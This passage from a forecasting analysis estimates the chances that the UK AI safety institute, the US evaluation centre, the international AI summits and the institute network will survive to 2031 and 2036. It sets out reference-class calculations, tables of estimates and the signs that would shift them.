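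The centre is still active in other ways. In October, the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark produced through its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem would not count as an evaluation by the centre under the definition above, because it is a set of tests rather than the government's findings about a particular model.

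### The summits and the network

For the summits, the calculation gives equal weight to the two conflicting reference classes. The result is about a 73% chance of lasting five years (the average of 95% and 50%) and a 70% chance of lasting ten (the average of 90% and 50%). The calculation doesn't adjust for staff or legal basis, because the bodies in both classes, like the summits, had no secretariat or treaty.

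Three other adjustments seem justified. Switzerland and the UAE have agreed to host the next two summits, which adds five percentage points to the five-year estimate but nothing to the ten-year one. An informal organisation can count as alive in the historical data for years after its last meeting, but this forecast requires a summit within a particular two-year period. Both estimates therefore fall by five points. Competition from other forums lowers the five-year estimate by ten points and the ten-year estimate by 15.

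Some of that competition now comes from Britain, where Burnham plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants governments to agree that humans must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers should be open about the risks, and that independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The G20 already brings together most of the leaders whose attendance matters to the AI summits. If AI became a regular subject there, leaders would have less reason to attend a separate meeting.

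The results are 63% for a summit in 2030 or 2031 and 50% for one in 2035 or 2036.

The network's chances depend partly on the British institute, which coordinates it. If the institute survives, the network might have an 85% chance of meeting in 2031 and a 75% chance in 2036. These figures are somewhat below the rates for informal organisations, because the United States could leave or a UN body could take over the work. If the British institute closes, the chances might fall to 50% and 40%. The estimate for 2031 is therefore:

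0.89 × 0.85 + 0.11 × 0.50 = 81%

The same method gives 64% for 2036.

| Event | By 2031 | Reasonable range | By 2036 | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute exists | 89% | 75–96% | 70% | 50–88% |
| US centre exists and publishes evaluations | 44% | 25–65% | 29% | 10–50% |
| Leaders attend an AI summit | 63% | 40–85% | 50% | 25–75% |
| Institute network meets | 81% | 60–93% | 64% | 40–85% |

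The ranges are judgements about how much the estimates would change with other reasonable choices, not confidence intervals. For example, starting from Kaufman's rate and keeping the same multipliers would raise the British institute's estimates to 99% for 2031 and 97% for 2036. Starting from Lewis's rate with no adjustments would give 82% and 68%.

The choice of reference class affects the forecast for the summits more than any of the adjustments does. With the same adjustments, the survival forecast for 2031 would be 85% if it were based only on informal organisations and 40% if it were based only on the earlier summit series.

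The four events are also not independent. A serious AI accident could increase support for all four bodies, and if Britain closed its institute, that would harm the network too.

### Do other forecasts agree?

No published forecast, prediction-market question or expert survey seems to give probabilities for these four events. The nearest substitutes are researchers' general predictions and governments' own plans.

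The researchers disagree about whether informal bodies like the summits last. Debre and Dijkstra predict that large international organisations with substantial staff "are here to stay", but think their results raise doubts about networks and informal arrangements. Vabulas and Snidal are more confident that informal organisations last. An estimate of 63% lies between these views, although neither study made a prediction about AI.

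Governments' plans give more reason for optimism. The American bill would authorise money for the centre until 2032, and the summits have hosts until 2028. But governments can change their plans, as Mexico did after planning to host a cyberspace conference.

### What should change the estimates?

Some of the most useful evidence will come in the next two years. The table shows how each development would change the estimate for 2031. The figures for the two institutes come from changing one step of the calculation, while those for the summits and network are judgements.

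| Sign | Event affected | Estimate for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament puts the UK institute into law | UK institute exists | 89% → 94% |
| The UK institute loses its political support, for example through a large budget cut | UK institute exists | 89% → 78% |
| Congress puts the US centre into law | US centre exists and publishes | 44% → 52% |
| The US centre publishes an evaluation of a named model by the end of 2027 | US centre exists and publishes | 44% → 55% |
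| The US centre publishes no such evaluation by the end of 2027 | US centre exists and publishes | 44% → 29% |
| A government agrees by the end of 2028 to host the summit after the UAE's | Leaders attend a summit | 63% → 75% |
| No government agrees by then | Leaders attend a summit | 63% → 40% |
| The United States leaves the network | Network meets | 81% → 70% |
| The network does not meet in 2027 | Network meets | 81% → 55% |

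A British statute would make only a small difference by 2031 because the institute's risk is already low. It would matter more later, raising the institute's estimated chance of surviving to 2036 from 70% to 84%. The figures for both countries assume that a statute halves the risk even when it is passed years after an institute's founding, which may be too optimistic. The government's legislative programme for 2026 contained no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In October, though, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office. A law requiring companies to give the institute access to their models would be more valuable than one that only confirmed its existence, because it would also protect the institute's work.

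For the American centre, publications are a better sign than legislation, because a statute would make closure harder but would not stop the centre from keeping its findings secret. Appointing a permanent director would be mildly encouraging, though after the events of 2026 it would be sensible to wait to see whether the new director stays a year.

The Geneva summit is already very likely to go ahead as planned, so its doing so would reveal little about the long-term future of the series. It would be more informative if few national leaders came, or if the UAE postponed its summit. Another warning sign could be G20 leaders agreeing to the Manchester Compact and deciding to review it every year. The AI summits might then struggle to find another host, even though governments were taking AI safety more seriously.
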